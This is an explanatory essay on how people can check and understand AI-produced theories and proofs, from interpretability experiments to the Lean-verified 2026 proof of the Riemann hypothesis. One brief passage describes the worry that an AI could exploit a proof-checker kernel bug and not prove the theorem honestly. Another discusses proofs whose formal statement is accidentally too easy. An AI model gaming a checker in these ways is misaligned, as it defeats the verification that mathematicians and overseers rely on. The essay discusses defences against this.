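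One group studied explanations written by language models, another studied concise explanations by experts, and a third learned from examples alone. All three groups then solved 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. The models' explanations helped no more than examples alone. The experts' explanations helped people who had done better at the start. Yet three language models, including two that had written explanations, had rated the machine-written explanations above hand-made templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

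The results are exploratory, and the explanations came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's much stronger models may explain better.

### A clear formula can distract from its mistakes

Safety proposals depend on readers noticing when a theory is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. Both versions of the model predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

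As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict, which is Lipton's test of simulatability. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst at this. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model. Following them would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants.

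The most important test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout.

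However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the mistake by reading the formula, and they chose the apartment because they saw that its extra bathrooms would be overvalued. Participants had the same formula but were asked to estimate prices, not to look for flaws. The results suggest that auditors should examine the theory as a separate task, and that people who use its answers should make their own estimate first or get a warning about unusual cases. The experiments don't show that readable theories are useless for oversight. The participants were members of the public, and experts who spent days on a formula might do much better.

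### Learning what a machine hasn't written down

People can also learn from machines that give them no theory to read. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, and its knowledge is stored in its weights. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that human players lack. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected.

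Researchers studying AlphaZero kept only the chess concepts that an earlier, weaker version of it could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then tested whether the remaining concepts were missing from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of them. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts that were left, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

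All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves.

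Even a larger trial would be better evidence of skill than of understanding a theory. The grandmasters never received a statement of any concept, and the researchers doubted that their own descriptions fully captured the concepts. One concept involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns so that a queen sacrifice would work several moves later. A player could learn to find such moves without being able to say when the idea fails. The selection also favoured teachable concepts, so we can infer little from the results about the concepts it excluded.

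Some machine discoveries are easy to understand once they have been made. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people choose routes through networks of rewards and losses. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups discovered it. In 15 other groups, the first generation included three programs that had learned the strategy, and each later generation learned by watching players from the previous generation.

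In nine of these groups, people still used the strategy in the fourth generation after the programs. In each generation, about 30 to 50 percent of participants described it in writing, though nobody had explained it to them. The strategy was hard to find because people avoid losses, but it fits in one sentence. How hard a theory was to discover is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to read. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast the strategy with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can but hasn't yet given them a new intuition for how proteins fold.

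### Limits in principle

None of these experiments can show that a theory is permanently beyond human understanding. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no such theory exists, and that people can understand anything that can be explained. His argument builds on the theory of computation. A universal computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can run, and a person with enough paper can do the same by following the program's steps. Deutsch concludes that other minds could surpass human ones only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with machines. He considers belief in a realm that human explanation can't reach no better than belief in the supernatural.

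In a 1989 paper on consciousness, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, can never grasp what an electron is. McGinn thinks that human minds, which also evolved, are probably closed to some theories too, and that the explanation of consciousness may be one of them.

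Deutsch's defenders can answer that people, unlike monkeys, have a language in which they can build up the concept of an electron step by step. People have used it to understand quantum physics and distant galaxies, which their ancestors never needed to understand. McGinn's side can reply that a person can write down a theory, or carry out its calculations, without understanding it. Someone could follow the five-state Turing machine for a year and a half without learning why it stops. Deutsch's argument therefore depends on both computers and people's ability to create explanations being universal, and the evidence for the latter is mainly the past success of science.

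The dispute may be impossible to settle by observation, because somebody may later find the right concept for understanding a theory that nobody understands now, as people eventually did for the proof of the Robbins conjecture. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues also leave open how to test whether something is impossible to explain.

### Limits in practice

The dispute matters less for overseeing an AI than it might seem, because people have to decide within months or years whether to trust a theory. Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand given unlimited time, but a reader's time and memory are limited.

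People can hold only a few items in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven, and later estimates are closer to four. But a familiar group can count as one item. Chess masters who glance at a position from a real game remember far more pieces than beginners do, because they recognize groups of pieces. When the pieces are placed at random, most of that advantage disappears. Experts can therefore take in a bigger theory than newcomers can if it is built from patterns they know. If a machine's theory uses new patterns, even experts have to spend time learning them.

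The length of a career is a firmer limit. Someone who studies one page of difficult material an hour, for 2,000 hours a year over 50 years, gets through 100,000 pages. At that pace, a climate model with a million lines of code, printed at 50 lines to the page, would take ten years to read. The million one-page theories about the drug would take ten careers. Good concepts could greatly shorten the work, but somebody has to find them first, which in some cases took mathematicians centuries.

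Most people have always depended on simplified accounts of science, and Jeannot considers whether machine-written theories would be any different. He worries that people might need AI to explain the theories as well as produce them, with no obvious way out of that dependence. When a physicist simplifies quantum mechanics for the public, other physicists know the full theory and can object if the account is misleading. If nobody has had time to learn a machine's theory, no human can check a simplified account against it.

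## How proofs too long to read came to be trusted

In 1976 two mathematicians proved the four color theorem with the help of a computer, and mathematicians have since had to decide what to do with proofs that nobody can read in full. At first they relied on partial checks and trust in the authors. Some later developed a better method, in which people read only the theorem's statement and a small program checks the proof. In November 2026 this method let mathematicians accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a day after its release, though reading it would take longer than a human lifetime.

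### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, any map whose countries are each in one piece can be coloured with four colours so that countries with a common border always differ. Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

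Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem in 1976 by extending Kempe's approach. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and four colours would be enough for every map with fewer countries. The proof shows that this smallest map can't exist.

Kempe's method shows, for example, that the smallest map needing five colours has no country with exactly four neighbours. If it had one, we could shrink that country to a point and colour the rest of the map with four colours. If the neighbours used only three of them, the fourth would be free for the missing country. Otherwise the neighbours are, say, red, blue, green and yellow in order. We follow all the chains of red and green countries that lead away from the red neighbour. If none reaches the green neighbour, we swap red and green along these chains, which turns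 the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If a chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chains that start at the blue neighbour frees blue. Either way, four colours are enough, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs five.

A configuration is a particular arrangement of neighbouring countries. It is reducible if an argument like this one shows that the smallest map can't contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set whose configurations are all reducible proves the theorem, because the smallest map would have to contain a configuration that it can't contain.

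Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so these cases form a very short unavoidable set. But Kempe's mistake was in the case of five neighbours, and nobody has repaired his argument for a single country of that kind. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of larger configurations.

To show that their list was unavoidable, Appel and Haken gave every country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. Leonhard Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12 on any map where exactly three countries meet at each corner, the only case that matters. They then used 487 rules to move charge between nearby countries without changing the total. Since the total is positive, at least one country must end up with a positive charge. They went through the arrangements that could produce such a country and showed by hand that each contained a configuration from the list.

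A computer showed that the configurations were reducible. The largest have a ring of 14 countries around them, and there are 199,291 ways to colour that ring, not counting those that differ only in the names of the colours. Roughly, the program had to extend each colouring to the countries inside the ring, if necessary after colour swaps like Kempe's. The published list had 1,834 configurations, and the checks took about 1,200 hours of computing.

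Philosophers argued over whether Appel and Haken's computer-assisted argument was a proof, and many mathematicians distrusted the computer. But the significant errors readers found were in the part people had checked by hand, which came with more than 400 pages of microfiche. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, worked through about 40 percent of that part for a thesis in 1981 and found a significant mistake in the rules for moving charge. Appel and Haken corrected it in a 741-page book in 1989, along with several mistakes other readers had found.

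In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the original proof of the four color theorem, gave up and made their own. Their 1997 version follows the same strategy with only 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, and a computer can check both parts within hours. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever verified all of the hand-checked part of the original, though mathematicians had been citing the theorem for two decades by then.

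A sceptic could still ask whether the programs did what the 1997 paper described. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research answered this in 2005 by writing the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), including a proof that the configuration-checking program is correct. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* gives the 29 years between Appel and Haken's proof and Gonthier's as an example of how far formal proof used to trail research. By 2005 few mathematicians still doubted the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, recalls in his slides for the talk *The rise of formalism in mathematics* that mathematicians hardly reacted to this or the other formal proofs of the time.

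### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramids in which greengrocers stack oranges. These fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales proved the conjecture in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. The conjecture covers every possible arrangement of infinitely many spheres, so Hales first had to reduce it to a finite number of calculations.

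He did this by looking at one sphere at a time, together with its close neighbours. If the spheres have a radius of 1, a cluster includes every sphere whose centre is within 2.51 of the central sphere's centre. A single cluster can be denser than the pyramid by leaving its surroundings less dense, so Hales could not just compare densities. He designed a score that corrects for this, and proved that if no cluster scores higher than the pyramid's clusters, no arrangement of spheres throughout space is denser than the pyramid. A cluster has a limited number of spheres and can be completely described by about 150 numbers, so the problem became finding the maximum of a function of about 150 variables.

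That function is too complicated to maximise directly, so Hales divided the problem into cases. Lines between neighbouring spheres form a net around the central one, and any cluster that could beat the pyramid must have one of about 5,000 nets, which a program listed. For each net, Hales replaced the score with a simpler function that is never lower. A computer can find this function's maximum by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits. If that maximum is no higher than the pyramid's score, no cluster with that net can beat the pyramid. If it is higher, the simpler function may be too high an estimate, so the program splits the case into smaller ones and repeats the calculation. The whole proof required solving about 100,000 linear programming problems.

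Computers also round numbers, and a rounding error could hide a counterexample. Hales therefore had the computer store a lower and an upper limit for each number, and calculate limits for the result of every operation that were certain to contain the true value. If the upper limit of the final result is low enough, the true value must be too.

Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The journal appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but couldn't certify all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the theoretical part in 2005.

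The referees' figure of 99 percent was a judgement, not a calculated probability. It sounds high for a single theorem, but mathematicians build on one another's results. If a later theorem relied on 69 results, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 69 were right would be only about 50 percent.

Hales wasn't satisfied with it either. In 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, which he estimated would take twenty years of work. He and his colleagues first rewrote much of the argument and corrected errors in the original text, none of them fatal. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light for most of the proof and Isabelle for the list of nets. Just one part of the formal proof, which establishes more than 23,000 inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours to check. The project finished in August 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors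 published an account of it in 2017.

### How a proof assistant works

Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check a formal proof by hand, down to the basic rules of logic, but people leave it to software because there are so many steps.

In Lean, a proof is an object, like a number or a list. Every object has a type. The type of 5 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A function that takes a pair (p, q) and returns (q, p) is therefore a proof of "if A and B, then B and A".

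The kernel works out the type of such an object and compares it with the statement. Here p has type A and q has type B, so (q, p) has type "B and A", which matches the statement. If somebody wrote (p, q) by mistake, the type would be "A and B", and the kernel would reject the proof. A proof about every natural number is also a function, which takes a number n and returns a proof for that n. Lean can express all ordinary mathematics in this way, though the objects may be huge.

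To produce such an object for a long proof, people, and now AI systems, write short commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction", which other programs expand into the full object. These programs are large and have bugs, but a mistake normally produces an object of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or whether the author understood it.

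A proof assistant's kernel can be much smaller than the proofs it checks. HOL Light's has a few hundred lines, which a programmer can read in a day. Readers who trust the kernel and the axioms don't have to trust the proof, but they do have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they had in mind, which no software can do for them.

Buzzard shows on his blog Xena how easily a statement can go wrong. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) he gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

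for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The statement looks right but is false, because natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Every attempt to prove it would fail, and somebody would notice. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author required a, b and c to be positive, but mistakenly added elsewhere that c must be smaller than a. The statement would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines.

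Lean code may also prove something other than what its readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Even when the code and the paper state the same theorem, they may prove it differently. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an article by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A reader of the paper is then studying an argument that no kernel has checked.

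### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no paper

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value if the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

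The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but that if the hypothesis is true, the primes never stray far from their expected frequency. For instance, there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of their number is off by at most about 2 × 10^12.

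On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and the analogous statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge published a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 17.4 million lines. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments. Printed at 50 lines to the page, the code would fill about 348,000 pages, which would take 174 years to read full-time at a page an hour.

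A written version exists too, but Alpöge decided not to publish it. He announced its length as more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. A few days later he admitted that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave the old figure on 4 December. Even 60,000 pages would take 30 years to read at the same pace, though Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

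The four-page note is short enough to read, but it describes the argument in fragments. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that these fragments don't make sense to experts in the field, one of whom told the magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

### How the Lean community certified it

In a blog post eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Is the formal statement the one that mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its large library of human-reviewed mathematics, answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They declared full confidence in the proof.

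They could answer the question about the statement quickly because Alpöge's final theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was in Mathlib before the proof and that experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.

Compiling the code mostly required a big enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same file of raw proof objects. Compiling isn't enough by itself, because Lean may report success without having checked the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells authors to make sure that the build includes the file with that theorem.

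Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks on the day of the release and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A module is a single file of Lean code:

| What could have gone wrong | Sutherland's check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the code contains errors | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| The proof assumes something extra | List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
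| Somebody has altered mathlib | Compare 8,322 mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Some steps bypassed the kernel | Run every module through Lean's kernel again | All accepted |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Run three other kernels | All accepted |
| The theorem isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Compare its statement with mathlib's | The same |

The list of axioms shows whether a proof has gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but it then lists an additional axiom for every theorem that depends on the gap. The three standard axioms are assumptions that mathematicians routinely make. One, for example, is that an element can be chosen from any collection that isn't empty.

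Comparing the statements takes more than comparing their text, because a Lean library can define its own zeta function under a name that looks the same on the screen. If that function were never zero, the "Riemann hypothesis" would be true of it and provable in one line. To rule this out, members of the community wrote a short file that imports only mathlib and states the theorem, with the placeholder "sorry" for its proof. A program called Comparator then checked every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly, and confirmed that the theorem in the submitted proof has the same statement and rests on the same definitions. A second, independently written program made the same comparison and also found a match.

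Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that Lean users had found very few serious kernel bugs until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them and found several in a short time. Some people began to worry that an AI would find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner has never seen an AI exploit a bug this way unless someone had asked it to.

Running several kernels makes such a trick much harder. If two kernels with unrelated faults each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a million. But programmers who implement the same logic may misunderstand it in the same way, or the logic itself may have a flaw. Breitner had therefore just written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.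 It checked the whole Riemann proof in three and a quarter minutes.

Some of the checks had minor problems. Five modules exceeded the default step limit of one kernel, lean4lean, and passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche couldn't process one construction in the proof and returned no verdict. The joint statement lists Lean's own kernel among the programs that had checked the file of raw proof objects, but Maier reports that this run was still in progress on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy has little effect on the result, since the same kernel had already accepted every module individually.

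Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof. That would be a concern if everyone had relied on his results, but other people had already compiled the code and run the checkers themselves. He also published the files and commands, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory could repeat the fastest check in a few minutes.

### What people still had to read

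Nobody had to read the 17 million lines. What people did have to read was mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes up two lines. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2

The reader has to notice that the natural numbers start at 0, the same detail that spoiled the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The expression −2(n + 1) therefore gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the zeros that Riemann left out. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one, which the condition excludes.

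The reader also has to know that mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. The construction is indirect and takes some effort to follow. But mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mathematician who reads those two short statements can be sure the definition is right without studying the construction.

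The proof relies on many advanced concepts that don't appear in the theorem's statement. Maier describes its central idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, as a long chain of "theta lifts", a tool from an area of number theory in which Alpöge admits to having little expertise. Lean needs definitions of all these concepts, but nobody has to read them either. If one differed from its usual mathematical meaning, the proof might be harder to follow, but the theorem would still be true.

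People also had to trust that at least one kernel was correct and that the comparison of the statements was sound. Very few mathematicians have read a kernel's code, but some programmers have. The code stays the same from one theorem to the next, so checking a new proof, however long, adds no code for people to read.

The statement can be a bigger problem. The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state in Lean because mathlib already had every definition it needs. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is spread over thousands of journal pages. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are essential to the theorem's statement, most of them absent from mathlib and written by AI. He hasn't met anybody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement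 is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is reasonable evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but much weaker evidence that it isn't accidentally too easy. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who also claimed to have proved the generalised hypothesis and had worked without AI. The draft was in ordinary mathematical prose that a person could hope to read, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that, about eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The next day, mathematicians were certain of Alpöge's proof, which no person could hope to read, but not of Masullo's.

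Mathematicians could also start to use the proof. Yates points out that they had already proved hundreds of results that begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those results now hold, because the hypothesis has been proved, whether or not anybody understands why it is true. Volunteers quickly combined Alpöge's code with an existing Lean proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, and Comparator accepted the combination.

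Using the theorem in this way requires only its two-line statement. To adapt the proof's method to another problem, someone would have to understand how it works, and Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from beginning to end.

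## Why AI-written proofs are long, and whether they can be made readable

A proof may be long because the theorem has no short proof, or because whoever produced it made no effort to keep it short. Both reasons may partly explain the 17.4 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore reports that Alpöge deliberately let the proof grow because he didn't expect it to be readable and finds big numbers funny. Landymore also contrasts the proof's 60,000 written pages with Masullo's much shorter human-written draft. Readers have found problems in that draft, so it doesn't show that the theorem has a short proof.

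Nobody knows yet how much of Alpöge's proof is necessary. There are measurements for other AI-written proofs, though.

### Wasted claims and missed repetition

OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics contains 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of these projects, chosen at random and containing about 36,000 theorems, with mathlib. Mathlib's contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them, so Aryal also included two human research projects that, like OpenAI's, aimed at particular results. The study measured the proof objects that Lean's kernel checks, not the text that people or machines type.

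Many proofs state intermediate claims. To prove that a ≤ c + 1 when a ≤ b and b ≤ c, one can first establish that a ≤ c and then use it. Naming a claim takes up a little space, and it saves space only if the proof uses the claim more than once. If a claim takes s steps to prove and the proof uses it u times, naming it makes the proof shorter when

(u − 1) × s > u + 1

If a proof uses a ten-step intermediate claim three times, stating the claim separately saves 20 steps and adds 4. If the proof uses the claim only once, stating it separately saves nothing and adds 2. Among OpenAI's proofs of at least ten steps, 40 percent are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in mathlib. Almost all of the extra length comes from claims that are used exactly once.

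A proof can also repeat a piece of reasoning that its author never named. To find such repeats, Aryal removed every intermediate claim, copying its proof to each place that used it, and had a program name every repeated piece worth naming. Realised compression is the length saved by the author's own useful claims as a share of the length saved by the program, with both savings measured in bits. One bit means halving the length. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps without any intermediate claims, the program cuts it to 500, and the author's claims cut it to 800. The program saves 1 bit and the author saves log2(1000/800), or 0.32 bits, so realised compression is 32 percent.

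| Source of the proofs | Longer with their intermediate claims | Compression realised | Compression realised without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by Math Inc.'s system Gauss | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The last column covers only proofs that don't use automation, which is a set of commands that make Lean work out routine steps, such as arithmetic facts, by itself. These commands write long, repetitive justifications into the proof object, and an author can't name anything inside them. Excluding proofs that use them makes the comparison fairer, and the AI-written proofs still do worse.

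But Aryal's averages imply that dropping the useless claims and naming the repeated pieces would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by only about 10 percent, and a typical mathlib proof by about 2 percent, which is too little to explain millions of lines. Larger savings may come from general lemmas that apply to many different cases. The study counted only exact repeats within a single proof, so it couldn't detect missing lemmas of this kind.

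Several apparent differences between OpenAI's proofs and human ones turned out to be misleading or doubtful. The median OpenAI project has 27 steps per theorem and the median mathlib project 18.5, mostly because OpenAI's proofs use automation more often (21 percent of them, against 4 percent of mathlib's). The human research projects have just as many steps per theorem (29) and as many unused assumptions. OpenAI's proofs also looked slightly more compressible than mathlib's, but not once Aryal set automation aside. In data from 67 projects, OpenAI seemed to save more than mathlib by reusing lemmas across a project, but the difference was no longer significant with 94 projects.

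The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was still unusual. Aryal found that it differed from mathlib's 5.8 times as much as random samples of mathlib differ from the rest of the library, and more than three times as much after allowing for automation. Some of this difference may reflect subject matter, which the comparison of steps didn't control for.

The human comparison is limited to 11 research projects from only two efforts. The smaller AI collections date from older versions of Lean, and 11 to 67 percent of their theorems no longer compiled, with longer proofs more likely to fail. Claude Code wrote all the analysis code, which Aryal tested against mathematical results that the measurements had to satisfy. One test failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors that Aryal then fixed. No one read the proofs to judge their clarity, so the study measures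 how economical they are but not how hard they are to follow.

### A valid proof earns the whole reward

Developers train theorem-proving systems largely by rewarding them when a proof checker accepts their proofs. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, argues that nothing in this training favours readable proofs over unreadable ones. Checking a proof is free and instant, whereas readers' opinions are slow to collect and don't affect the reward.

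Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, made the same point about short proofs and showed what the systems of the time produced. One example is a competition problem about whole numbers x and y that satisfy

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517

Macbeth's own solution has three steps. The equation implies that y² ≤ 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and a computer can try all 45 values. The AI-written solutions to such problems contained much irrelevant material, partly because the systems didn't take full advantage of Lean's automation.

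Macbeth recommends proofs made of a few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm with a precise purpose. People find such proofs hard to write but easy to read. They can be short on the page even when their proof objects are enormous, because Lean fills in all the details. The size of a proof object, which Aryal measured, is therefore a poor guide to how much a person has to read.

### Making proofs shorter

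If the training reward causes some of the length, a second program should be able to remove it. Aryal reviews several that try. ImProver (2024) rewrites a proof to improve a measure the user chooses, such as length. ProofOptimizer (2025), a model trained to simplify proofs, more than halves their length on competition problems. LeanPolish (2026) offers tens of thousands of small, verified edits that shorten proofs, and Proof-Refactor (2026) reorganises generated proofs into reusable lemmas.

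These tools can safely try any edit because the kernel rejects those that break the proof. If half of a proof can be removed and the rest still proves the theorem, the theorem didn't require that half, which came from the method that produced the proof. But competition problems are small. The Riemann proof would have to be halved ten times to reach 17,000 lines, or about 340 pages, and nobody has shown that a reduction close to this is possible.

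A shorter proof isn't always clearer. In mathlib, about three-quarters of intermediate claims are used only once. These claims make a proof slightly longer, but they organise it and show the reader where the argument is going, as the claim that a ≤ c does. A tool that minimised length would delete them. The kernel can confirm that the shortened proof is still valid, but no program can check in the same way whether it is easier to understand.

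### How mathematicians digested a three-line formula

A machine-found result can leave much work to do even when it is short from the start. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. It is the claim that any such map that can be undone near every point can also be undone as a whole. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map for which this is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an AI model, with work that led to the map. Proof assistants confirmed the result the same day.

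The map fits on three lines, and anyone can check by hand that it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it has no overall inverse. It is much harder to see why such a map exists. For it to be invertible near every point, a certain determinant must be constant. With polynomials of degree seven, as here, that determinant could have 1,329 other terms. These all have to cancel, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, and the formula doesn't show why the terms cancel.

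A day later the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Digestion means turning a correct but opaque result into one that people can understand and reuse. Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as little specialised geometry as he could.

The explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, so the cubic alone doesn't determine which pair was multiplied. Knowing that the linear factor's root was close to 1 is enough to identify the pair, even after a small change to the cubic, because a small change moves the roots only slightly. So multiplication can be undone near each pair whose factors share no root, but not as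 a whole, and a counterexample needs both properties.

The remaining step is to find a collection of pairs equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao specifies one and confirms by calculation that it works, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why. His reworking of the proof reduces more than a thousand apparent coincidences to a few.

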